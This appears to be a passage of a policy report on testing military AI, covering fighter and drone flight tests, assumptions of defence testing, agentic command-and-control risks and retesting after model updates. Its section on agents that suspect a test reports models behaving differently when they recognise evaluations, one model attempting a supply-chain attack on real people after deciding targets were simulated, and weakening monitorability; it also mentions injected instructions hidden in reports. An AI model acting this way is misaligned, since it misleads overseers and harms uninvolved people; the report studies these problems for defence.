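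*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes such differences in a small interceptor that researchers moved from simulation to flight. The first flights went badly, and the team could not tell whether the flying or the target-tracking was at fault. It therefore switched to virtual targets, which removed the tracking problem, and flew six engagements against a stationary target and eight against a moving one. The trained controller could intercept a virtual target, and its flight resembled the simulation. In earlier flights, however, it had received measurements only 10 to 20 times a second, compared with 40 to 50 in training. Simulated engagements had also ended when the interceptor reached its target, so the controller had not been trained for what came next. In flight, it passed through the virtual target and sometimes manoeuvred violently to find it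 again.

A model's test results also depend on the aircraft it flies and that aircraft's controls. *BVR Sim* (2026) tested a simulated air-combat program trained only on an F-16, running 960 engagements per aircraft against a fixed opponent. On four aircraft it had never flown, the program won an average of 45.5% of engagements when engineers matched the low-level flight controls to each aircraft, and 13.2% when they left the F-16's controls in place. The trained program was the same in both cases, so its score reflected the combination of program, controls and aircraft, which is a good reason to keep testing whole systems. All the engagements were simulated, so the figures do not show how any real aircraft would perform.

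### An F-16 under AI control

The best-known flight test of trained agents used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. DARPA trained its dogfighting agents in simulation, and its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) announced that they first flew the real aircraft in December 2022. The team made 21 test flights by September 2023, ending with dogfights against a crewed F-16.

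The testers worked up to the dogfights as they would with any risky aircraft. They began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and then flew the jets nose to nose, within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reported that the team also tested whether the AI agents obeyed safety limits, combat training rules and restrictions on where they could fire. Safety pilots aboard could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights, according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024).

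That account doesn't fit easily with Wallin's, in which test pilots switched the program off because its manoeuvres alarmed them. They may have done so on other flights, or intervened when they didn't strictly need to. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) adds that the pilots also switched between agents to compare them. A published count of interventions, with reasons, would be more useful than either account.

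The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, nearly 5,000 per flight on average, so the flights were not 21 clean trials of one agent. If they had been, they would have supported a reliability of about 87%. The flights are good evidence that a careful team can test learning agents in a fighter without an accident, but weak evidence about how often any particular agent would make a dangerous mistake.

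They also show little about combat. When the Pentagon publicised the dogfights in April 2024, it did not tell DefenseScoop who had won. A few months earlier, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said of DARPA's work that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". That qualification matters because a dogfight with agreed starting positions and no missiles from beyond visual range leaves out much of what decides a real fight.

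A later test on the same aircraft shows how testers can learn more from a few flights. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a software layer between the pilot and the controls that calculates when a command would take the aircraft past a safety limit and changes the command in time. In September 2024 it passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. Fourteen successful random trials would support a reliability of only 81%, but these flights provide stronger evidence because the testers chose hard cases and the layer is mathematically guaranteed to maintain the limits if the engineers' description of the aircraft is accurate. The flights therefore mainly had to check that description. A human was flying, so the test did not show how the layer handles an AI pilot's commands, but the same guarantee should apply to them.

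### Flights of the drone wingmen

The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025 respectively. In each, flight software handles the basics of flying, and separate mission software, sometimes called the AI pilot, turns a person's broad instructions into manoeuvres.

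In February 2026 the YFQ-42A flew with another company's mission software and followed commands from a ground operator for more than four hours. The Air Force wanted to prove that it could move such software between aircraft (The Aviationist, *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs*, 2026). The YFQ-44A went further that month by switching from one company's autonomy software to another's in flight (Cranny-Evans, *Anduril's YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI*, 2026). Passing these integration tests shows that the parts work together, but not that the mission software makes good decisions.

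A YFQ-42A crashed on 6 April, and a safety review found that its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. David Alexander, the president of General Atomics, said the new autopilot had made about 43 flights, compared with nearly 700,000 sorties for the company's standard one (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Under the zero-failure rule, even 43 flights without a crash would have ruled out only crash rates above about 7% per flight. Ruling out rates above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 flights without a crash.

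*YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) points out that the faulty autopilot was separate from the AI pilot, so the crash is not evidence against trained models. It does support testing the whole aircraft, because a specialist who examined only the mission software could have approved it without preventing the crash.

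The Air Force announced the first missile firing, by the YFQ-44A, on 15 July. U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says testers first flew the aircraft with inert weapons to check its handling, then checked in simulation that it carried out an operator's commands, and only then fired. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reported that the missile was inert and the target existed only as data. A person decided to release the weapon, as Air Force policy for these aircraft requires. On 1 December, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the YFQ-42A had fired its first missile from an internal bay, also at a digital target.

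Firing at a digital target is a sensible way to check the weapon release, the data link and the engineers' simulations, but it cannot show whether the aircraft would recognise a real opponent that was jamming its sensors. The Air Force awarded contracts to develop and produce the first of these aircraft on 17 June, before it had even this evidence. Committing this early is common in defence purchasing, but it makes problems found later more expensive to act on.

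### Where existing tests are strong and weak

Existing tests work best when they measure a whole system under conditions that testers can stage. They catch slow data links, bad autopilots and mismatched controls, which a model's accuracy score does not reflect. They also handle safety of flight well, because testers can start far from dangerous conditions, keep a safety pilot or an independent limiter, and approach those conditions in steps.

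Existing tests can also show how crews use a system, and they are starting to produce this evidence for the new aircraft. During the YFQ-42A's pause in April, airmen from an experimental operations unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, flew several YFQ-44A sorties. Singsit (2026) reported in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* that the Air Force controlled a YFQ-44A from an F-22 in flight in October. Such flights can show whether a pilot flying a fighter has time to supervise a second aircraft. They provide much stronger evidence when testers plant a few mistakes and record how often the pilot misses one.

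Existing tests are weak on failures rarer than about one in 1,000, because no live programme can run enough trials to count them, and on conditions that nobody staged. A separate AI authority would have the same limits. Specialists who read the training data could reduce the number of trials needed under either arrangement. If they found almost no snow in the data, the testers could run 299 trials in snow instead of spreading them evenly over three kinds of weather. These weaknesses therefore support adding AI expertise more than they support adding a second approval.

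The methods also depend on having a right answer to compare with. Testers can easily check whether a picture contains a tank, but a battle plan is harder to judge. Breaking Defense (2025) described an Air Force experiment in which AI aids gave operators more plans, faster. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and an official concluded that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. Experts have to agree on what counts as a failure before anyone can calculate how many trials such an aid needs.

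## Where test results stop predicting AI agents

In the Air Force's experiment with planning aids, experts could read each plan and look for mistakes. An AI agent gives them much more to check, because before presenting a plan it may query a dozen databases, hand parts of the job to other agents and consult notes it kept from last week. Richard and colleagues examined how this affects defence testing in their August 2026 study of command and control, the work of directing forces on a mission. They conclude that an agent can pass properly run tests that poorly predict its behaviour in the field.

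### A study of documents

Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and extracted 240 test practices. They ran no experiments. They counted a practice only if its source described what testers examine, at what stage of the system's life and against what criterion. They then identified the methods' assumptions about the system under test and compared them with seven properties of agents, such as persistent memory and the ability to delegate. About a dozen interviews with testers, acquisition staff, AI evaluators and policy specialists helped them interpret and qualify the results.

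This design can reveal gaps in published practice and explain why a method's logic fails for a certain kind of system, but it cannot show how often agents fail or how far test scores would differ from performance in the field. Secret programmes, or experienced range staff using methods not recorded in any manual, may already have closed some of the gaps. The interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts, so they are not a representative sample of the profession.

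### Eight assumptions

The study finds eight assumptions behind established testing and sorts them into four groups:

| Group | What testers assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a few cases from each |
| | They know what inputs the system will receive when they design the test |
| | The system's tools, databases and connections are settled before deployment |
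| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same behaviour |
| | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change |
| | The system pursues the same objective throughout |
| Composability | A component behaves in the whole system much as it did alone |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it |

A camera that marks vehicles satisfies most of these conditions fairly well. All eight are harder for an agent to satisfy. This includes the condition about declared changes, because an agent that keeps notes can change without an update.

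### Why testers must judge the whole sequence

In the first illustration, an agent tracks units across a theatre of war and proposes where to send them. In one run, it moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. In another, it moves the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both outputs are correctly formatted unit reassignments, so a tester who sorts outputs by type would put them in the same class and might check only the harmless one.

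The tester could add a class for screening units, but other dangerous combinations would remain. The agent builds its proposals by combining units, data feeds and goals, and nobody can list every combination in advance. Its tools may also let it do things that no commander authorised.

An agent can reach a sensible recommendation through a bad run. Two runs might both end with advice to send a fuel convoy by the northern road. In the first, the agent reads the engineers' report and finds that the bridge is open. In the second, the agent fails to open the report, invents its contents and happens to be right. The agent also cancels a drone flight over the southern road to free a data link. A tester who marks only the recommendation would give both runs full marks.

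The second run is worse in two ways. An agent that invents bridge reports will eventually send a convoy to a broken bridge, and the tester has missed a chance to discover this. Cancelling the flight also did harm that good final advice does not undo.

Errors can also build up, because the result of each step becomes the input to the next. If an agent took 50 steps, got each one right 99% of the time and never recovered from a mistake, it would complete about 60% of its runs correctly. Real agents sometimes detect an error and sometimes build on it, so testers cannot calculate the success rate by multiplying scores for single steps. They have to record complete runs and decide which sequences of steps are acceptable. For the convoy, they might require the agent to read a current bridge report before choosing a route, and forbid it to cancel another unit's flights.

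### When the agent chooses its own sources

In a designed experiment, testers change one condition and hold the others constant so they can attribute any difference in the results to that change. Attributing the difference becomes difficult if the agent responds to the change by looking for information elsewhere.

Suppose testers want to know how jamming affects an agent that maintains a map of ships. They show it the same ships with and without jamming, but jamming makes the agent rely less on its own fleet's radar and more on reports from allies. Some invented results show the problem:

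| Main source | Without jamming | With jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Own radar | 90% accurate, in 80% of runs | 85% accurate, in 20% of runs |
| Allied reports | 70% accurate, in 20% of runs | 65% accurate, in 80% of runs |
| All runs | 86% accurate | 69% accurate |

Accuracy falls by 17 points overall, but jamming lowers it by only five points with either source. The other 12 points come from the agent's switch to allied reports, which are less accurate than the radar with or without jamming. The experiment confounds jamming with the choice of source, so an engineer who saw only the bottom row might spend money protecting the radar when the agent would do better to keep using it.

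The 17-point drop is a fair measurement for a fleet with the same radar and allies, but it may be wrong for a fleet with different sources. The table sorts the results by source, but this does not fully solve the problem. If the agent turns to allied reports mainly when the sea is crowded, those runs may score badly because of the crowding rather than the reports.

Testers can separate the causes better by making the agent use a particular source in some runs and letting it choose in others. They can also log where each input came from and when the agent obtained it. Richard and colleagues caution that such records do not fully prove causation. The runs with a prescribed source are also limited because they test an agent with less freedom than the one that will go to sea.

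An agent that maps ships and chooses its own sources also decides where its map is incomplete. If it overlooks a gap, it will not search there, and the map will look finished. Testers need an independent record of where the ships were to find what the agent missed. They also need to plant hostile text in the agent's sources, because a language model can mistake a sentence in a report for an instruction. A correctly formatted report can still contain an instruction to ignore a submarine.

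The list of sources can also grow after testing. When another country connects its system to a coalition network, the certified list of connections and the boundary showing which decisions each country is responsible for are immediately out of date.

### Two staffs and three subagents

In the study's example for stability, two staffs give a planning agent the same problem and receive different plans, although neither has made a mistake. Small differences early in a run can change everything that follows. Testers must therefore measure the normal variation between runs before they can say that a new version is better or worse. At the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 runs of each version. Richard and colleagues cite research on ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the reported effects of seven were smaller than the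 variation between runs.

An agent's objective may also shift. If an agent reorders a commander's priorities, it may be responding to new intelligence, or it may have misunderstood the commander. The new list can look the same either way, and defence testing has no settled criterion for telling the two cases apart.

Composability fails when plans that are sound separately conflict once combined. In the study's example, a planning agent assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents, and each returns a sound plan. The supply plan may assume that the force moves on Tuesday, while the strike plan assumes Thursday. Testing the subagents separately could not reveal the contradiction, because it arises only when the planning agent combines their work. Staff officers would once have compared those dates when they coordinated the plans, but the agent now coordinates them.

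A 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt gives this worry some empirical support by showing that safe components can make an unsafe combination. An attacker who combined two apparently safe models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% when attacking either model alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack on general-purpose models, so the figures do not transfer to a military headquarters.

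### The officer who approves

Human supervision is usually presented as a safeguard against all these problems, but testers also assume it. The supervisor must know what the agent is doing, what it will probably do next and where it becomes unreliable. The supervisor also needs the authority and time to stop the agent.

The first limit may be the time an officer has to check the agent's proposals. If the agent proposes reassigning units whenever their status changes, its rate of proposals determines how long the officer has for each one. At 20 proposals an hour, the officer has three minutes for each. In a heavy battle the agent might make 120 an hour, which leaves 30 seconds. Experience can only partly make up for the lack of time, since studies of people supervising remote vehicles have repeatedly found that the time available is one of the best predictors of whether they take over successfully.

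A high approval rate for an agent's proposals can mean that the agent is nearly always right or that the officer has stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to record when operators reject a proposal and why. If officers reject 18 of 20 planted mistakes in a quiet hour but only six in a busy one, the commander should plan on the lower figure.

Research on operators shows that more automation usually improves routine work but leaves people slower to notice a failure and less able to recover from it. Explanations from the machine do not reliably help and sometimes make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

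Approval also comes late in the process. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes language-model agents that break an instruction into tasks, then keep collecting and prioritising data until they reach the goal. It adds that developers are already building, testing or selling such agents for battle management. By the time an officer sees a proposal, the agent has interpreted the order and decided which reports matter, so the power to approve gives the officer little control over either choice.

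Richard and colleagues do not assess how testers could restore effective supervision, and they call this the largest gap. Assessing it would take experiments with people, and an agent stable enough for them to learn when to trust it. The gap is a problem for programmes such as Agent Network, whose sponsors rely on commanders to make the decisions.

### Passing the test without supporting the claim

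Suppose a planning agent completes 299 exercise problems without a serious error. Under the zero-failure rule, this result supports a claim of 99% reliability if the problems were independent. The programme has met its test plan, and every number in the report is correct.

In the field, the agent has two more databases, a month of accumulated notes and a new subagent, and the officer has half as much time. The 99% figure still describes the exercise, but the report gives no reason to expect the same result in the field. The study's main conclusion is that the argument is the part of the assurance case that fails, so a programme can meet the requirements of the process without justifying confidence in the system.

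Testers can usually name the new conditions a camera is likely to meet and film them. With an agent, several conditions may change together, and the agent may cause some of the changes itself.

The conclusion is logically convincing, since an agent that chooses its sources does not have a fixed set of inputs. How much less accurate this makes the predictions is an empirical question. The loss may be small for an agent with one narrow job and three databases, and Richard and colleagues base their remedy on that possibility.

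### Claims that testers could defend

They want programmes to make narrower claims and state what remains uncertain, rather than claim that an agent is reliable in general. They derive ten claims from the first three groups of assumptions, and four of these claims, in whole or in part, matter most here.

The first is that the agent works within a bounded mission. It might plan supply convoys for one brigade, using six named databases, and have no part in strikes. Developers of automated cars similarly declare the range of weather, roads and speeds in which a car may drive itself. Testers can then sample scenarios from the declared range and report how much of it they covered. Kapusta and colleagues likewise expect programmes to document how they will bound generative AI. The method doesn't transfer perfectly from cars to military agents, because a battlefield is harder to describe than a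 road and includes an enemy.

A programme could also claim that its testers can recognise when an agent reached an acceptable answer through a bad sequence of actions. The testers would record every step and check the steps against rules about their order, such as a rule that the agent must consult the current no-strike list before it proposes a target. Such rules still work when the agent words its plans differently each time. However, they catch only the failures that somebody anticipated, and labelling individual steps by hand takes a lot of time.

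Some researchers use another language model to judge an agent's recorded steps. On software tasks, judges that gathered their own evidence were almost as reliable as human reviewers. But no judge did well on every kind of task in the first set of agent runs that experts had labelled for testing such judges. Rewording the marking instructions without altering their meaning changed the verdicts. Changing the agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the false positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would therefore use these judges to explore results and select runs for closer review, but not to certify a system.

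Enforced limits provide stronger assurance than test results. Software placed between the agent and its tools can check each proposed action against a set of rules and block any that breaks them. One rule might prevent the agent from moving a screening unit without the commander's approval. Engineers can prove properties of the rules before deployment, much as they did for the safety layer on the modified F-16. The method works only for rules that a programmer can state exactly, which excludes instructions such as "support the main attack". An agent might also do harm through a series of actions that are each permitted.

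The last of the four claims is that run-to-run variation stays within a stated range. Testers repeat the same task with the model, settings, tools and starting memory fixed, and compare both the results and the steps. They need to report each task separately because an agent that averages 90% over ten tasks might fail each one time in ten, or it might complete nine every time and always fail the tenth. The difference matters to a commander who relies on the tenth task. The measured range applies only to the starting memory the testers used.

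When runs differ, testers can replay one with the recorded tool responses and change a single item, such as an old note in the agent's memory. This can identify what caused the difference, though a replay covers only what the recorder captured. For teams of agents, testers can insert known faults where one agent hands work to another and see how far the faults spread. An agent that checks each handover will catch a badly formed message more easily than a well-formed one with the wrong date.

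Most of these methods come from outside command and control and have not been tested there. Some researchers are trying to build checks into military planning agents. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system that divides planning among a pathfinder, an analyst, a planner and a validator, then runs the plan against a simulated enemy and scores it. This could stop an unworkable plan from reaching an officer. But an agent that revises its plan until it scores well in a simulator may exploit the simulator's mistakes, so testers would need a different simulator or a live exercise for the final trial.

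*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a design proposal, warns that inaccurate mission analysis makes flawed courses of action significantly more likely. This is a reason to examine the agent's early steps closely, since a tester who scores only the finished options may not know whether a flaw came from the planning or from the mission analysis before it.

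### Agents that suspect a test

All these methods depend on the agent behaving in a test roughly as it would in service. Language models increasingly recognise tests, and some then behave differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines commercial models before release. On 2 December, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI were weakening. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reported the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

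An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Evaluators measured the two figures differently, so the gap between them is not a reliable growth rate. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

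A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring whether models act on it. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic as finding this influence in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. To correct a score, testers need to know whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. The post objects that Anthropic reported neither.

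In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

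At OpenAI, by contrast, all six models in a larger comparison did worse in safety evaluations than in similar situations in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, also found that telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A test may therefore make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so testers cannot apply a standard correction.

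More trials do not remove this error. If Fable 5.2 always behaved as it did on that one task, 300 runs with the benchmark line would produce about 21 shortcuts, and 300 runs without it about 102. The first result would be statistically sound but a poor predictor of the second.

Military exercises may be unusually easy for an AI agent to recognise. They often involve invented countries and tidy scenarios, and staff mark messages as exercise traffic so that nobody mistakes them for real orders. Removing those marks would make the test more realistic but could endanger people outside it. Testers can avoid much of the problem by running the agent on live data alongside working staff, without letting its actions take effect, but they then cannot see what those actions would lead to.

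An agent can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, an attack through software that others rely on, against real, uninvolved people. In later experiments, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. A programme office should not be allowed to dismiss a command agent's unlawful strike proposal on the grounds that the agent had noticed it was in an exercise.

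An agent's written reasoning is also uncertain evidence. Monitoring systems commonly use one language model to read another's actions, its reasoning or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties this monitoring relies on were weakening faster than they had expected. Testers should therefore give more weight to an independent log of what an agent did than to the agent's own explanation.

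### What a separate authority could add

Moving the test to another office would not by itself solve any of these problems. If an AI authority used the same exercises, an agent that recognised them would get the same scores. The authority's experiments would be confounded in the same way, and it would still need working officers to find out whether people could supervise the agent.

Defence testers could do better with more access to the models. AISI can examine models before release, and Anthropic's investigators can look inside a model for signs of test awareness. A range team that receives only a finished product through an ordinary interface can do neither. A central team that tested shared models for every programme could also negotiate this access with each developer.

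That team could be part of the existing test system, and the department could write the team's access into DOT&E's AI manual when it extends the manual to generative AI. Developers may resist handing over their most valuable models, but they could let cleared testers examine the models at the developers' premises. The operational testers would still have to define the mission, write limits with the commander and test the agent with a tired staff.

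The case for an approval gate is a little stronger for agents than for cameras. Somebody must be able to refuse a system if the tests do not support the claim made for it, even if it has passed every planned test. A reviewer in a separate AI office could do this, and so could DOT&E for the programmes whose plans and reports it already reviews. In either office, a reviewer who only confirmed that the tests had taken place would miss the fault that Richard and colleagues consider most serious.

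## Whether test evidence survives updates

Even a reviewer who examines the whole argument for a system judges one version of it on one date. Defence ministries do most testing before fielding, such as an operational test ahead of full production. That works for a troop carrier built to much the same design for ten years. But a trained model may change every month, or the enemy may change while the model stays the same. In both cases, the test report gradually stops reflecting how the system performs in the field.

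### What changes after the test

If the surveillance drone's engineers retrain its model with 2,000 new pictures of snow, the training adjusts the same weights that the model uses in summer. The model may improve in snow but get worse in woodland, and someone has to measure whether it has. The Department of Defense manual on testing AI warns that training several times on the same data can produce different models. The old results are still a reason to expect similar performance, but they come from a model the unit no longer uses.

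A commercial developer can replace a model completely. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven software. In such an arrangement, one company supplies the model, another builds the system around it, and a headquarters relies on both. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the programme can still use its tests of the network and the screens, but it has to redo most of its tests of the model's answers. It may have no way to find out what the developer changed.

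Results also age when nobody touches the software, for example when the enemy starts to cover its tanks with netting.

Agents also change in a less visible way, because they accumulate memory. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of the battlefield from one watch to the next. It passes on both sightings and its own inferences without marking which is which, so the relieving officer cannot tell them apart. The software and its version number have not changed since the test, and nothing in current practice prompts a retest. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the test evidence valid but remove the main reason for having the agent.

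### What a monthly retest costs

Suppose the army wants to show 99% reliability in one set of conditions, which takes 299 trials without a failure. Repeating that test after each monthly update would take 299 × 12 = 3,588 trials a year. A range that can stage ten trials a day would need 359 days.

A full retest may be more than the testers need. If the previous version was good enough, they mainly want to know whether the new one is worse. Suppose the old version finds 95% of armoured vehicles and the new one finds only 90%, which doubles the number it misses. The number of trials that each version needs is:

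n = [1.645√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.95, p₂ is 0.90 and p̄ is their average. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The comparison requires about 343 independent trials of each version, or 686 in all. Testers who reuse last month's results for the old version need only 343 new trials, or 4,116 a year, but then the effects of a foggy month could be mistaken for those of a bad update.

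Recorded scenes make the comparison much cheaper. Testers feed the same footage to both versions, so a hard scene is hard for both, and only the scenes on which the versions disagree show which is better. If D is the share of those scenes and d is the fall of 0.05, the testers need this many scenes:

n = [1.645√D + 0.842√(D − d²)]² / d²

| How the versions' mistakes overlap | Scenes with disagreement | Scenes needed |
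|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 14% | 344 |
| New version repeats four in five of the old mistakes | 7% | 171 |
| New version repeats all the old mistakes | 5% | 122 |

In the middle case, testers would expect about ten scenes that only the old version gets right and two that only the new version gets right. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that bad for the new version would occur about 2% of the time.

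The scenes still have to come from separate flights. The method works best for a model that processes what its sensors record but doesn't control anything, because two versions of a program that flies an aircraft will steer it to different places and be in different situations after a few seconds.

### Why a test set wears out

Testers will want to reuse their 171 scenes every month, but each use makes the scores less trustworthy. Suppose developers produce 20 candidate models that all find 90% of vehicles, and pick the one that scores best on a set of 300 scenes. Chance alone moves each score by a percentage point or two. If the candidates' mistakes are unrelated, the chosen model will score about 93%, but soldiers will receive a model that finds only 90% of vehicles. Scores may become even less reliable if developers can see the individual scenes, because they can correct the failures on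 those scenes without fixing the underlying weakness.

The manual's independent test set guards against this because developers never see it. Testers can also limit what they tell developers to whether a version passed. They can move scenes that developers have seen into a less secret collection and replace them with new footage. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of briefing slides, advises testers to save data for future use because their first split between training and test data will almost certainly be wrong.

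### Keeping the evidence current

The less secret collection is a regression suite, a set of cases that every new version must pass. The drone's suite might hold 500 scenes, including every scene from the field in which an earlier version is known to have missed a tank. A computer runs them after each retraining, and engineers investigate any scene that used to pass and now fails. CDAO wants this testing built into the software that developers use to train and track models. The suite catches only faults that someone has recorded, so units that report a fault have to send back the footage too.

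Change thresholds decide when the suite is not enough. The army would agree them before fielding:

| Change to the drone | What testers repeat |
|---|---|
| More training pictures from the same camera | The suite and a comparison on sealed scenes |
| A new camera | The above, plus flights with operators |
| Sending positions straight to artillery | The full operational test |

European AI law makes a similar distinction. *Update Opacity* (2026), a study of how governance handles changing AI systems, gives the example of a system that moves from supporting decisions to automating them, a change of purpose that requires a new assessment. A threshold can also depend on performance, such as a two-point drop in any terrain, but this requires a reliable score from the field.

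With staged fielding, a few units get the new version first. Suppose ten drones each fly two hours a day for two weeks and pass 200 vehicles an hour, one in a hundred of them armoured. Together they pass 56,000 vehicles, including 560 armoured ones. If the update doubles the false-flag rate from 2% to 4%, operators will see about eight false flags per drone each hour instead of four and will probably complain on the first day. If it cuts detection from 95% to 90%, the drones will miss 28 more armoured vehicles, and operators will have no way of knowing.

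Monitoring in service is meant to find such misses. If the model is known to have detected 95% of armoured vehicles, testers need about 150 confirmed examples to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 90%. If one vehicle in a hundred is armoured, they must check 15,000 vehicles, or 75 hours of footage, including everything the model did not flag. Another kind of monitor needs no reviewer. It compares the images with the training data and raises an alarm when they look different. However, snow might trigger the alarm even when detection is unaffected, and a few logs tied across a turret might cause the model to miss the vehicle without triggering it.

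For agents, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen twin, a copy with the model, settings and starting memory that testers certified. Engineers periodically give the twin a sample of live inputs and compare its behaviour with the deployed agent's. A difference larger than the normal variation between runs suggests that accumulated memory has changed the agent, but it doesn't show whether the change is an improvement. This method requires live inputs to be sent back and a commercial developer to be willing to keep the old model running.

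Evidence can also carry an expiry date. The drone's summer results might lapse after six months, at the first snowfall or when intelligence reports a new decoy, whichever comes first. A named officer would then have to arrange new tests or accept the uncertainty for a fixed period. Of these remedies, only this one can work without data from the unit, because it can rely on the date alone. It is also crude, since evidence can expire while the model still works well, or remain valid for months while the model performs badly.

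### Continuous security authorisation

Cyber specialists already approve software that changes constantly. An ordinary authorisation to operate covers one system as assessors found it. *cATO Evaluation Criteria*, from the Pentagon's chief information officer, explains that a continuous authorisation lets an organisation keep assessing and deploying parts of a system as long as they stay within agreed risk limits. Assessors continually judge the organisation's processes, its teams' skills and its use of an approved development platform. DAU's *Software Acquisition* describes automated cyber tests and monitoring that support continuous authorisation on the software pathway.

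The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect in September, extends some of these practices to AI. It applies to software in programmes of any cost, so it should cover the drone once it leaves the prototype stage. Defence organisations must set measurable benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, check them before deployment and monitor them in operation. DOT&E must ensure that testers accept automated results, including data from systems in use, if they are realistic enough. Periodic independent cyber tests continue, because automation provides only part of the evidence.

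Approving a process works when automated checks can find most of what might go wrong. A scanner can check every release for a known security flaw, but it can't detect that the training pictures lack a kind of netting the enemy began using last week. For a trained model, the process would have to include fresh pictures from the field and people to label them, which a security authorisation does not require.

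### When the links are cut

Most of these methods assume that footage, logs and complaints reach the developers fairly quickly. Under heavy jamming, a unit may have to keep recordings on the drone and hand over the storage cards days later. Under the instruction, development tools should work in disconnected environments, which lets a forward team run the regression suite on a laptop, but only with the test cases it brought.

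The footage that does return may also mislead. If the enemy shoots down the drones that fail to notice its vehicles, the surviving recordings will come mostly from flights on which the model did well. Collecting more recordings would not correct this bias. Testers can compare losses by area and stage trials in conditions like those where drones disappeared.

When communications links are cut, units are also left with different versions of a model. If one brigade has the March version and another still has January's, testers need current evidence on both, and a warning about one may confuse users of the other. A unit that expects to lose contact should therefore take a version whose limits are well understood, its previous version as a fallback, and expiry rules it can apply without outside help.

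### How well weapon programmes repeat tests

In December 2025 GAO reported on whether Pentagon test policies follow the practices of leading companies, which design, test and revise products in repeated cycles. The auditors visited three test organisations and examined eight weapon programmes. The report was not about AI, but retesting a model every month depends on the same practices. GAO wanted testers to help write the acquisition strategy, test repeatedly, collect users' views throughout, and use digital twins, which are virtual copies that engineers update with data from the real product. Policies for the software and urgent acquisition pathways included some of these practices, but policies for the major and middle-tier pathways, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not.

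GAO made 13 recommendations. The department accepted seven, accepted five in part and refused one:

| Who would change policy | Recommendations | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 3 | Accepted |
| Army | 3 | Accepted |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | 1 | Accepted |
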